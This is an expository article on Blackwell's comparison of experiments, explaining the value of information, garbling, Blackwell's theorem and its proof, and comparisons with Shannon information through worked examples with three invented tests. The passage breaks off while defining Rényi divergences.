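# Blackwell's comparison of experiments: when one information source beats another

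## What an information source is worth to a decision maker

Blackwell's comparison of experiments is a method in statistics and decision theory for ranking information sources by how useful they are to people making decisions under uncertainty. The American statistician David Blackwell developed it in two papers, *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), building on an earlier method by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. The central result, Blackwell's theorem, covers the case where one source is at least as good as another for every decision anyone might face. Most comparisons are narrower and involve calculating what each source would add to a single decision. That calculation comes first here because the theorem builds on it.

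### States, signals and three tests

A *state* is the unknown fact that matters to the decision, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a stock will rise. The examples below have two states, good and bad. The decision maker's *prior* is the probability they give each state before any new information comes in.

An *experiment* is any source of information about the state. The word comes from statistics, but a blood test, an opinion poll or a stockbroker's tip all count. Each possible outcome of the experiment is a *signal*, and the probability of each signal in each state is a complete description of the experiment. With finitely many states and signals this fits in a table with one row per state, and each row sums to 1. Three invented tests will serve as examples throughout:

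| State | A: "good" | A: "bad" | A: blank | B: "good" | B: "bad" | C: "good" | C: "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Test A reveals the state half the time and otherwise gives no answer, so it is never wrong. Test B always gives an answer, which is right 90% of the time in either state. Test C works like Test B but is right only 70% of the time.

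Both designs are standard. *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) illustrates the type that includes B and C with an urn that holds six red and four green balls in one state and four red and six green in the other, so drawing a ball is a test with 60% accuracy. It also describes "diluted" experiments, which, like Test A, sometimes return only an error message. The names of the signals don't affect a test's value. A test that is wrong 90% of the time is Test B with its labels swapped, so it is as useful as Test B, while a test that is right exactly half the time is worthless.

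After seeing a signal, the decision maker revises the prior into a *posterior*, the probabilities of the states given that signal. Under Bayes' rule, the decision maker multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the signal in that state, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the two states are equally likely at first. A "good" from Test B then raises the probability of the good state from 0.5 to 0.9, and a "good" from Test C raises it to 0.7. Test A moves it to 1 or 0, or leaves it at 0.5 if the result is blank. The average of the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, always equals the prior. For Test A, this average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

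### From a table to a value

A *decision problem* is a set of actions with a payoff for each action in each state. In *Economics of Information Systems* (1969), the economist Jacob Marschak gives the example of a doctor choosing among three actions (surgery, radiotherapy, no treatment) for a patient who may be in either of two states (cancer, no cancer), which makes six payoffs. Payoffs are measured in utility, meaning that the decision maker wants only the highest expected payoff.

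The *value of an experiment* is the highest expected payoff reachable by choosing the action after seeing the signal. Marschak writes it in a form equivalent to

$$V = \sum_{s} \max_{a} \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\, P(s \mid \theta)\, u(a, \theta)$$

where $\theta$ runs over the states, $s$ over the signals and $a$ over the actions, $p(\theta)$ is the prior, $P(s \mid \theta)$ is the entry in the experiment's table and $u(a, \theta)$ is the payoff. It is easiest to work from the inside out. For a given signal and action, the inner sum adds up the payoffs across the states, each weighted by the probability that this state holds and this signal appears. The decision maker takes the action with the highest such sum, which is also the best action at the posterior, since the weights are the posterior probabilities times the overall probability of the signal. The outer sum then adds up the results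 over the signals.

Without the experiment, the decision maker has to choose one action in advance, and the best expected payoff is $\max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, u(a,\theta)$. The *value of information* is $V$ minus this amount. It can't be negative, because the decision maker can ignore the signal. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, measures a signal by this difference, while Tamuz uses $V$ itself. Both measures rank experiments the same way in a given problem, because the amount subtracted is the same for every experiment. The formula leaves out the price of the experiment, which Marschak subtracts separately.

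In a simple guessing problem, the two states are equally likely, a correct guess pays 1, and a wrong guess pays 0. With no test, the expected payoff is 0.5. After a "good" signal from Test B, guessing "good" contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 to the expected payoff, while guessing "bad" would contribute 0.05. The "bad" signal contributes another 0.45, so Test B is worth 0.90. By the same calculation, Test C is worth 0.70. Liang shows that, in general, a test of this kind that is right with probability $q$ adds $q - 1/2$ to the expected payoff without a test. Test A contributes 0.25 when it returns "good", 0.25 when it returns "bad", and 0.25 when it is blank and the decision maker has to guess, so it is worth 0.75.

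The act-or-abstain problem heavily penalizes acting in the bad state. Acting yields 1 in the good state and −20 in the bad state, while abstaining yields 0 in both. The states are again equally likely. Without a test, acting has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 10 = −9.5, so the decision maker abstains and gets 0. With Test A, the decision maker acts on a "good" result, which is always right and occurs with probability 0.25, and abstains otherwise. Test A therefore has a value of 0.25. With Test B, acting on a "good" result contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.45 − 1 = −0.55 to the expected payoff. Abstaining is better even after a "good" result, the most encouraging signal Test B can give, so Test B has a value of 0. Test C also has a value of 0.

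| | Guessing problem | Act-or-abstain problem |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.50 | 0 |
| Test A | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Test B | 0.90 | 0 |
| Test C | 0.70 | 0 |
| A test that always reveals the state | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Test B is informative in the ordinary sense, because it moves the probability of the good state from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1. But acting is better than not acting only if the posterior probability $q$ of the good state satisfies $q > 20(1 - q)$, which means $q > 20/21$, or about 95.2%, and Test B never raises $q$ above 0.9.

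### Why accuracy can be worthless up to a threshold

The act-or-abstain problem is a case of a general finding by Marschak about two-action decisions and two-signal tests that are equally accurate in both states. As accuracy rises from one half, the value of such a test can stay flat up to some threshold, then rises linearly.

Marschak locates the threshold using *regrets*, the loss from taking the wrong action in each state. In the act-or-abstain problem the regret is 1 in the good state (the forgone gain from acting) and 20 in the bad state. Weighted by the prior, these are 0.5 and 10. The threshold is the larger weighted regret divided by the sum of the two, 10/10.5 = 20/21. For a test with accuracy $p$ above the threshold, the value is what perfect information would give, less the sum of the weighted regrets times the error rate:

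$$V = 0.5 - 10.5\,(1 - p)$$

A test that is right 96% of the time is therefore worth 0.08, one that is right 98% of the time is worth 0.29, and a perfect one is worth 0.5. To match Test A's 0.25, a test of this kind would have to be right about 97.6% of the time. In the guessing problem, the two weighted regrets are equal, so the threshold falls to one half and there is no flat stretch.

Marschak's formula also covers tests that are more accurate in one state than in the other. In the act-or-abstain problem, a test has value only if it is more than 20 times as likely to return "good" in the good state as in the bad state. For Test B the ratio is 9. A test that never returns "good" in the bad state meets the condition even if it rarely returns "good" in the good state. Treating Test A's blanks as "bad" produces such a test, and it keeps the full value of 0.25. A test for this problem needs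 to avoid returning "good" in the bad state, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it does so.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains the flat stretch in terms of posteriors. With finitely many actions, each action is best over a range of posteriors, so information that leaves the posterior in the same range as the prior does not change the decision. In the act-or-abstain problem, abstaining is best for every probability of the good state up to 20/21, and the prior of 0.5 is well within that range.

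This has an odd consequence for buying information in small amounts. Suppose someone runs Test B twice, with independent errors. The first run alone is worth nothing in the act-or-abstain problem. But two "good" results in a row have probability 0.81 in the good state and 0.01 in the bad state, so acting on them contributes 0.405 − 0.1 = 0.305, and the pair of runs is worth more than Test A. In the guessing problem it goes the other way: the first run adds 0.40 and the second adds nothing. If the runs agree they confirm the first guess, and if they disagree the probability is back at 0.5, where one guess is as good as the other. (Liang sets a version of this as an exercise, for a test with 75% accuracy.)

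Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that such increasing returns are a general feature of information. According to the summary in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000), they argued that the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero, so the returns to any useful information must increase over some range. Radner and Stiglitz themselves noted that how general this is depends on what counts as a small amount. For example, a version of Test A that reveals the state with probability $r$ and is otherwise blank is worth $r/2$ in the act-or-abstain problem, which is positive whenever $r$ is. Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far the posterior moves from the prior on average, and shows that the marginal value is positive from the start if the decision maker gets the most useful experiment of each amount. With the least useful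 experiment of each amount, small amounts are worthless at almost every prior. Marschak's threshold therefore seems to depend as much on using accuracy to measure the amount of information as on the decision problem.

The straight line also depends on there being only two actions. In Marschak's counterexample, a farmer divides a field between a crop that does well in wet weather and one that does well in dry weather, with diminishing returns to each. Every shift in the forecast changes the best division a little, and the value of the forecast rises along a curve. Tamuz uses another standard problem of this sort, in which the decision maker states a number between 0 and 1 and incurs a penalty equal to the squared distance from the truth, coded as 0 or 1. The best number to state is the posterior probability that the truth is 1. With equal priors, a test with accuracy $p$ reduces the expected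 penalty by $(p - 1/2)^2$, which is 0.16 for Test B and 0.04 for Test C. Test A reduces it by 0.125. Any accuracy above one half is worth something here, though the first few percentage points are worth very little.

### Adding noise to a test

Test C has not beaten Test A or Test B in any of these problems, because adding some noise to the results of either test makes it equivalent to Test C.

A *garbling* of an experiment replaces each signal by a random new one, with odds that depend only on the old signal and not on the state. Marschak describes it as a random device between the experiment and the decision maker, who sees only what comes out of the device. To turn Test B into Test C, let the device flip Test B's answer a quarter of the time. The final answer is right if Test B was right and the device left it alone, or if Test B was wrong and the device flipped it:

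$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.7$$

This holds in both states, so the result has exactly the same table as Test C.

Test A can be reduced to 70% accuracy in two steps. First, a fair coin toss replaces each blank result with "good" or "bad", which makes the test right 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the time. Then reversing the answer 10% of the time lowers the accuracy to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* uses the same coin toss on a test with three signals, which have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and the same probabilities in reverse order in the other. Splitting the middle signal evenly between the outer two leaves a two-signal test that is right 75% of the time.

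In matrix terms, a garbling multiplies the experiment's table by a second table, which has one row for each old signal and one column for each new one. The second table for the route from Test A to Test C is:

| Signal from Test A | New signal "good" | New signal "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| blank | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The essential part of the definition is that this table does not depend on the state. A device that flipped Test B's answer only in the bad state would not be a garbling, because its builder would already need to know the state. A garbling does not have to involve chance. Dropping the last digit of a measurement is a garbling, and so is running a test twice and forgetting the second result.

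No garbling of Test C can produce Test B. Garbling averages posteriors together, so it can't move them outside their original range. With equal priors, Test C's posteriors go no further than 0.3 and 0.7, while Test B's reach 0.1 and 0.9.

The ranking of Tests A and B depends on the payoffs and the prior. Test B is better in the guessing problem, and Test A is better in the act-or-abstain problem. But if the prior probability of the good state in the act-or-abstain problem is 0.9 instead of 0.5, with the same payoffs, Test B is worth 0.61 and Test A only 0.45. In Blackwell's order, one experiment is *more informative* than another if it is at least as valuable in every decision problem and for every prior, or, as *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) puts it, if "every decision maker prefers" it. Checking this directly would mean going through infinitely many decision problems.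 Can we tell from the two tables alone when one source is better for all payoffs and priors?

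## Blackwell's theorem and why it holds

The two tables are enough. By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is more informative than another exactly when the second is a garbling of the first, and whether a garbling exists depends only on the tables. For two experiments E and F with finitely many states and signals, the following conditions are equivalent:

- E is at least as valuable as F in every decision problem and for every prior.
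- F is a garbling of E. In matrix terms, $EM = F$ for some garbling table $M$.
- Every plan that is feasible with F is feasible with E.
- For every prior, E's posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of F's.

A *plan* gives the probability of each action in each state. A plan is feasible with an experiment if some rule for responding to the experiment's signals produces it. For example, acting whenever Test B returns "good" produces the plan of acting 90% of the time in the good state and 10% of the time in the bad state. No rule produces this plan with Test A. To keep the probability of acting in the bad state to 10%, someone using Test A can act on at most a fifth of the blanks, so they act at most 60% of the time in the good state.

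A *mean-preserving spread* spreads out the points of a distribution without changing their average. With equal priors, Test C's posteriors are 0.3 and 0.7. Replacing 0.7 with 0.9 three quarters of the time and with 0.1 otherwise keeps the average at 0.7. Similarly, replacing 0.3 with 0.1 three quarters of the time and with 0.9 otherwise keeps the average at 0.3. The results are 0.1 and 0.9, equally often, which are Test B's posteriors.

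The spread is the garbling run backwards. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, gives the formula. Let $\alpha_j$ be the overall probability of signal $j$ from E, $\beta_k$ that of signal $k$ from F, and $M_{jk}$ the chance that the garbling turns $j$ into $k$. Then

$$t_{kj} = \frac{\alpha_j M_{jk}}{\beta_k}$$

is the probability that the original signal was $j$, given that the garbled one is $k$. Averaging E's posteriors with these weights gives F's posterior after $k$. When Test A is garbled into Test C, a final "good" started as "good" with probability 0.45, as a blank with probability 0.5 and as "bad" with probability 0.05. The average posterior is 0.45 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.7, as it should be.

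### Imitation

One direction of the theorem is easy. If F is a garbling of E, someone who has only E can draw a fictitious signal of F, using the odds in the garbling table, and respond to it as they would to a real one. Renou and Venel (2023), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, put the argument this way. In each state the fictitious signal has the same distribution as a real signal from F, so it leads to the same plan and the same expected payoff. In symbols, a response rule is also a table, $D$, and

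$$FD = (EM)D = E(MD)$$

so $MD$ is a rule for E that produces the plan $FD$. The payoffs match state by state, so the argument works for any prior. Nobody would actually want to do this, because the best rule for E is at least as good as the imitation.

The same conclusion follows from the posteriors. The best expected payoff at a posterior $q$ is the maximum of straight lines in $q$, one for each action, so its graph is convex (it never bends downwards). This payoff is $\max(q, 1-q)$ in the guessing problem and $\max(0, 21q - 20)$ in the act-or-abstain problem. The value of an experiment is the average height of the graph over its posteriors. Spreading the posteriors out without changing their mean can't lower that average, because the graph is convex.

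Renou and Venel apply the theorem to repeated decisions. In their example, the decision maker faces the same problem in two periods and weights them equally. The late source gives no information in the first period and reveals the state in the second. The early source is right 7 times out of 12 from the start and never improves. Averaged over the periods, the late source is equivalent to Test A and the early source to a test with 58% accuracy. Test A can be garbled into any test of this kind that is right up to 75% of the time, so the late source is at least as good for any decision. If the early source were right more than 75% of the time, some decision makers would prefer it.

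### Free information

A source is uninformative if the odds of its signals are the same in every state. It is a garbling of every experiment, because the random device can ignore the old signal and draw a new one from fixed odds. The theorem therefore includes, as a special case, the rule that free information never lowers the value available to a lone expected-utility maximizer. At the other extreme, every experiment is a garbling of a test that always reveals the state. Liang points out that this test's table is the identity matrix, which leaves any table it multiplies unchanged.

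The corollary is about averages taken before the signal arrives. If the prior probability of the good state is 0.9 and Test B returns "bad", the posterior is 0.5, so the decision maker is less sure than before. Expected uncertainty, however, cannot rise. QuantEcon explains that this holds for every measure of uncertainty that is a concave function of the posterior, such as Shannon entropy. The corollary is also limited to a lone decision maker, because other people may behave differently if they know that someone has the information.

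### From better decisions to a garbling

The other direction is harder to prove. If E is at least as valuable as F in every decision problem, then each problem has some use of E that does as well as F. These uses might differ from problem to problem, but the theorem requires a single garbling table that does not depend on the problem. De Oliveira (2018), in *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams*, gave a simple proof, which Liang sets out for finite experiments. The proof starts with an F that is not a garbling of E and constructs a decision problem in which F is strictly better.

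1. Let there be one action for each signal of F, and consider the rule "take the action named after the signal". With F, this rule produces a plan whose table is simply F's own table. Producing the same plan with E would take a table that turns E's signals into F's, which is a garbling. Since there is none, the plan is not feasible with E.

2. Treat each plan as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities. The plans feasible with E form a convex set, because tossing a coin to choose between two rules produces a plan on the line between their plans. The set is also closed and bounded. A response rule is a table of numbers between 0 and 1 with rows that sum to 1, and the plan depends linearly on those numbers.

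3. F's plan lies outside this set. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface can be placed between a closed, bounded convex set and a point outside it. This means that there are numbers $v(a, \theta)$, one for each action and state, such that

$$\sum_{a,\theta} v(a,\theta)\,\lambda(a \mid \theta) \;<\; \sum_{a,\theta} v(a,\theta)\,F(a \mid \theta)$$

for every plan $\lambda$ that is feasible with E.

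4. Use these numbers as payoffs and make all the states equally likely. Dividing both sides by the number of states turns them into expected payoffs. The largest possible left-hand side is then the value of E, and someone with F can get the right-hand side by taking the action named after the signal. So F is strictly more valuable than E in this problem.

The proof works because expected utility is linear in the plan, an explanation Wang (2026) also gives in *Complementary Information Sources*. Every flat surface therefore corresponds to a set of payoffs.

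Tests A and B show this in two dimensions. With two states and two actions, a plan is a point $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the probability of acting in the good state and $y$ the probability of acting in the bad state. The plans feasible with Test B fill a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (1, 1) and (0.1, 0.9). Acting only when Test A returns "good" gives the point (0.5, 0), which lies outside it. The expression $x - 20y$ separates this point from the parallelogram, because it equals 0.5 at the point and is never above 0 in the parallelogram. Its coefficients, 1 and −20, are the payoffs of the act-or-abstain problem. Multiplying the maximum values, 0.5 and 0, by the prior of one half gives the values found earlier, 0.25 for Test A and 0 for Test B. Any penalty above 4 would also separate the point from the parallelogram.

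The proof uses only one prior. It would work with any other prior that gives every state a positive probability, because dividing the payoffs in each state by that state's prior probability cancels the prior out. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (Perez-Richet, 2017) therefore proves a slightly stronger version, in which the prior and the set of actions stay fixed and only the payoffs vary.

Börgers, whose notes follow a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and M. A. Girshick, uses a game to get from many garblings to one. The first player chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each combination of a signal from F and a state. The second player chooses a garbling of E into F's signals, then pays the first the total expected loss under garbled E minus the total under F. If E is at least as valuable as F in every problem, the second player can keep this payment at zero or less whenever the losses are known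 in advance. The game has an equilibrium, so there must be one garbling that keeps the payment at zero or less for all losses. If that garbling produced some signal more often than F does in some state, the first player could assign a loss to that signal in that state alone and receive a positive payment. Therefore no entry in garbled E's table can exceed the matching entry in F's, and since the rows of both tables sum to 1, the tables are identical.

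Wang extends the theorem to someone who can consult only one of several sources and chooses it after learning what the decision is. For example, suppose a service tosses a coin to decide whether to run Test A or Test B, and discloses which one it ran. Test A alone is worse than this service in the guessing problem, and Test B alone is worse in the act-or-abstain problem. Being able to choose between the tests is never worse than using the service, because the better of two values is at least their average. Wang proves that a set of sources is at least as valuable as a given source in every problem only if the given source is a garbling of some such lottery over the set.

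### Who proved what

Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman defined the comparison in work that Blackwell cited in 1951 as a private communication. Under their definition, which doesn't use priors, E is more informative than F if someone with E can attain every list of expected losses, one for each state, that they could attain with F.

In a 1951 paper written for a 1950 Berkeley symposium, Blackwell proved that garbling an experiment never makes it more valuable, for any finite number of states. He proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein proved it for any finite number of states in 1951, for experiments with finitely many outcomes. In 1953 Blackwell gave a new proof, removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes, and introduced weaker comparisons that limit the number of actions. He credits Sherman with noticing that the finite two-state results had already appeared, "somewhat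 disguised", in Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's book *Inequalities* (1934).

### Checking two experiments

With two states, there is a test that needs no search for a garbling. Let $G_E(q)$ be the probability that E leaves the posterior of the good state at $q$ or below, and define $G_F$ in the same way. Then E is more informative than F exactly when

$$\int_0^t G_E(q)\,dq \;\ge\; \int_0^t G_F(q)\,dq \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

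Börgers shows that each integral is the average of $\max(t - q, 0)$ over the posteriors. This average is also the value of the experiment in a problem with two actions, where one always pays 0 and the other pays $t$ in the bad state and $t - 1$ in the good state. So with two states it is enough to check two-action problems, because sums of such functions, plus a straight line, can approximate any convex function of $q$. The straight line has the same average under both experiments, so it does not affect the comparison.

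With equal priors, the integrals for the three tests are:

| $t$ | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.275 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.425 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The integrals are all 0 at $t = 0$ and 0.5 at $t = 1$, and they are linear between the listed points, so comparing them at those points is enough. The integrals for Tests A and B are never below the integral for Test C. The integrals for A and B cross twice, so neither test is more informative than the other.

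Blackwell's 1951 proof for two states used these curves to build the spread. Suppose E's curve is nowhere below F's. Draw a tangent to E's curve that meets F's curve at $a$ and $b$. Then move all F's posteriors between $a$ and $b$ out to those two points, keeping the mean fixed. This lifts F's curve until it touches E's at the point of tangency. Repeating the step at more and more points brings the curves together. A theorem about martingales (random sequences whose expected next value is the current one) ensures that the steps combine into a single mean-preserving spread.

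Error rates provide an equivalent test, as Blackwell noted in 1953. Here, an error of the first kind is acting in the bad state, and an error of the second kind is abstaining in the good state. E is more informative than F if, for every rate of wrongful acting, its lowest possible rate of wrongful abstaining is no higher than F's. If the decision maker can tolerate a 10% rate of wrongful acting, the lowest rates of wrongful abstaining are 10% for Test B, 40% for Test A and 77% for Test C. If the decision maker must never act in the bad state, the lowest rate is 50% with Test A, while Tests B and C require always abstaining.

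With three or more states, these shortcuts don't work in general, but a computer can search for the garbling table directly. The unknowns are the entries of $M$, which must be non-negative, have rows that sum to 1 and satisfy $EM = F$. These conditions are all linear, so standard software for linear feasibility problems can solve them. QuantEcon runs a numerical search of this kind on its three-signal test and the two-signal version with 75% accuracy. Going from three signals to two, the search matches the target table to within about 5 billionths. In the other direction, the best attempt is off by 0.14. When no garbling exists, linear programming duality also gives payoffs for which F is better, much as the separating hyperplane does in the proof.

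### Whom to sample

In 1951, Blackwell applied his comparison of experiments to a sampling problem. A statistician knows how common two traits, H and S, are in a population and wants to find out whether they are linked. The share of people with both traits is either the product of the two frequencies, which means no link, or some other known number. The statistician can draw a person from those with H, those with S, those without H or those without S, and check for the other trait. The problem is to decide which of the four groups is best to sample from.

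Suppose that 10% of people have H and 30% have S, and that the share with both is either 3% (no link) or 6% (a link). With equal priors, the four experiments look like this:

| Group sampled | Chance of other trait, no link | Chance of other trait, link | Posterior of "no link" if present | Posterior of "no link" if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.636 |
| S | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.529 |
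| Non-H | 0.300 | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.488 |
| Non-S | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.636 | 0.488 |

For two-signal experiments about two states, the integral test reduces to comparing intervals. One experiment is more informative than another exactly when the interval between its two posteriors contains the other's. The interval for H runs from 0.333 to 0.636 and contains the other three, so sampling people with H is best for every decision that depends on whether the traits are linked, and sampling people without H is worst. The intervals for S and non-S overlap, but neither contains the other, so they are unranked.

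Sampling from H and reporting only a third of the positive results as positive is a garbling that imitates sampling from S, since it turns 0.3 and 0.6 into 0.1 and 0.2. Sampling from H and reporting every positive as negative and one negative in seven as positive imitates sampling from non-S. The differences in value can be large. Someone who has to guess whether there is a link after checking one person is right 65% of the time when sampling from H, 55% from S and about 52% from either of the other groups.

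In general, the rarest of the four groups is best, whatever the alternative share with both traits. Blackwell proved that replacing each of several independent experiments by a more informative one makes the combination more informative, so a sample of $k$ people from the rarest group is more informative than any other mix of $k$ people from the four groups. He added, without giving the proof, that it is also more informative than choosing each group based on the results so far. He left open whether two runs of E can be more informative than two runs of F when one run of E is not more informative than one run of F.

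### Other orders with two descriptions

Blackwell's theorem describes one order in two ways, by value and by noise. In *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, Yang and Yang (2026) work out which other orders have two such descriptions. They describe value by a class of functions that assign a payoff to each posterior, and information by a class of random moves from one posterior to another. For Blackwell's order, these are the convex functions and the moves that preserve the mean. An order has both descriptions exactly when it comes from a class of functions that is closed under maxima, meaning that for any two functions in the class, the function that takes the higher of their values at each posterior is also in the class. Equivalently, it comes from a class of moves in which any two permitted moves in a row amount to a permitted move. If people update by Bayes' rule, the class of functions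 has to include all the linear ones, which are the payoffs when there is no choice of action. Maxima of linear functions generate all the convex ones, so every such order is at least as demanding as Blackwell's. An order that ranks more pairs than Blackwell's, such as the one E. L. Lehmann proposed in 1988 and economists use for problems with ordered states, therefore can't have both descriptions under Bayes' rule.

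## Sources that the order cannot rank

Tests A and B are incomparable because neither test's posteriors are a spread of the other's. With equal priors, Test A's posteriors are 0, 0.5 and 1, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Test B's are 0.1 and 0.9, equally often. Spreading can't move a posterior of 1, because probabilities average 1 only if all of them are 1. Test B never gives a posterior of 1, so its posteriors can't be a spread of Test A's. Spreading also can't bring posteriors closer to 0.5 on average. Their average distance from 0.5 is 0.4 for Test B and 0.25 for Test A, so Test A's posteriors can't be a spread of Test B's.

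Such pairs are common. A test that is equally accurate in both states is a garbling of Test A if its accuracy is 75% or less, and is more informative than Test A only if it is never wrong. If its accuracy is between 75% and 100%, the two tests are incomparable.

### Fragile rankings with three states

With more than two states, a small change to an experiment can remove a ranking. In an example Blackwell gave in 1951, an experiment has two signals, and the chance of the first is 0, 0.5 and 1 in the three states. With equal priors, the posterior is (0, 1/3, 2/3) after the first signal and (2/3, 1/3, 0) after the second, so the middle state's probability stays at 1/3. Flipping the signal a quarter of the time produces a garbling with chances 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If that middle chance is raised to 0.51, neither experiment ranks above the other. A bet that pays 2 in the middle state and −1 in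 the other two breaks even at a probability of exactly 1/3, so the original experiment is worthless for deciding whether to take it. The experiment with 0.51 is worth (2 × 0.51 − 0.25 − 0.75)/3, or about 0.007. In general, Blackwell's experiment is more informative than another two-signal experiment only if the other's middle chance is exactly the average of its outer two.

The reason is that, with three states, a posterior is a point in a triangle, and the two posteriors of a two-signal experiment are the ends of a line segment. Garbling averages posteriors, so they stay on the segment, but even a slight change to them can move them off it. A third signal usually removes the problem. Liu (2026) proves in *Blackwell Boundaries* that if a source has as many signals as states, and its posteriors are the corners of a proper triangle (or the equivalent shape for more states), it is more informative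 than any experiment whose posteriors all lie inside that shape. Posteriors well inside the triangle stay there after a small change. The rule does not extend to sources with more signals than states, such as Test A. Test B is not a garbling of Test A, even though Test B's posteriors lie between 0 and 1.

### Why Shannon information does not settle the matter

A natural way to break such ties is to compare Shannon information, measured in bits. The Shannon entropy of a set of probabilities $p_i$ is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 when the outcome is certain. The Shannon information in an experiment is the average fall in entropy from prior to posterior. With equal priors, this is 0.50 bits for Test A, 0.53 for Test B and 0.12 for Test C. Garbling never raises Shannon information, so ranking by it never contradicts Blackwell's order. But for any given prior,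 this measure ranks every pair of experiments, including pairs on which decision makers disagree. It puts Test B slightly ahead of Test A, although Test B is worthless in the act-or-abstain problem.

The gap can be much larger. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, compare two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each with two signals, 0 and 1. There are three states and two actions:

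| State | Prior | Chance that $X_1$ = 0 | Chance that $X_2$ = 0 | Payoff of first action | Payoff of second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The prior has an entropy of 1.56 bits. After $X_1$, the posterior is (1/2, 1/2, 0) or (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) with equal probability, and the entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits. After $X_2$, it is (3/4, 1/4, 0) or (0, 1/2, 1/2) with equal probability, and the entropies are 0.811 and 1 bit. (Rauh and colleagues mistakenly print 0.415 instead of 0.811.) So $X_1$ reduces the entropy by about 0.31 bits on average, and $X_2$ reduces it by about 0.66.

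Yet $X_1$ is worth 1/2 in this problem and $X_2$ only 3/8, the same as always taking the first action. Much of what $X_2$ adds is about state 0, where the choice of action makes no difference. $X_1$'s advantage is odd because the two sources are equally good at telling state 2 from the rest, and $X_1$ carries no other information, since it treats states 0 and 1 alike. One could build $X_1$ from $X_2$ by merging those two states and averaging $X_2$'s behaviour over them. This adds noise before the experiment, not after it, and Blackwell's theorem doesn't guarantee that such noise lowers a source's value.

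A source that carries more Shannon information for every prior can still be worse for some decisions, as Körner and Marton showed in 1975. A test that is right 85% of the time in either state carries less Shannon information than Test A for every prior that leaves any doubt, yet it beats Test A in the guessing problem, by 0.85 to 0.75. $X_2$ does not carry more Shannon information than $X_1$ for every prior, although Rauh and colleagues present it as doing so. If the prior rules out state 0 and makes the other two equally likely, $X_1$ carries 0.46 bits and $X_2$ only 0.19.

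### Repeated runs

Blackwell's question about repetition was whether two runs of one experiment can be more informative than two runs of another when single runs are not. They can. Charles Stein usually gets the credit for the first example, in 1951, and Yaron Azrieli gave a simple one in 2014 that covers Tests A and B. In the guessing problem, the chances of a wrong guess are:

| Runs | Test A | Test B |
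|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.56% | 0.86% |
| 6 | 0.78% | 0.86% |
| 7 | 0.39% | 0.27% |
| 9 | 0.098% | 0.089% |
| 10 | 0.049% | 0.089% |
| 11 | 0.024% | 0.030% |

Test A leads to a wrong guess only if every run is blank and the guess then fails, so its error halves with each run. Over many runs, Test B's error is multiplied by about 0.6 per run on average, but it falls only at odd-numbered runs, because an even-numbered run can at most create a tie. The test with the lower error therefore changes several times, and from ten runs on it is always Test A.

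For this pair, the guessing problem also decides the ranking for every other problem. Someone with $n$ runs of Test A knows the state unless all $n$ are blank, which has probability $1/2^n$. To imitate $n$ runs of Test B, they must draw made-up results when all the runs are blank, using a method that doesn't depend on the state. These draws therefore add the same amount to a result's probability in both states, and this amount can't exceed the smaller of the result's two probabilities under Test B. The imitation is possible exactly when $1/2^n$ is no larger than the sum of these smaller probabilities over all possible results. That sum is twice Test B's guessing error, and $1/2^n$ is twice Test A's. So Test A is more informative than Test B at six runs, at eight, and at every number from ten upwards, but not at seven or nine.

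### Rényi divergences

Which pairs become ranked in large samples? Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, answer this for two states. Write $E_\theta(s)$ for the probability of signal $s$ in state $\theta$, and $\theta'$ for the other state. For $t > 0$ and $t \neq 1$, the *Rényi divergence* of order $t$ is

$$R_E^\theta(t) = \frac{1}{t-1}\,\log \sum_s E_\theta(s)^{t}\,E_{\theta'}(s)^{1-t}$$

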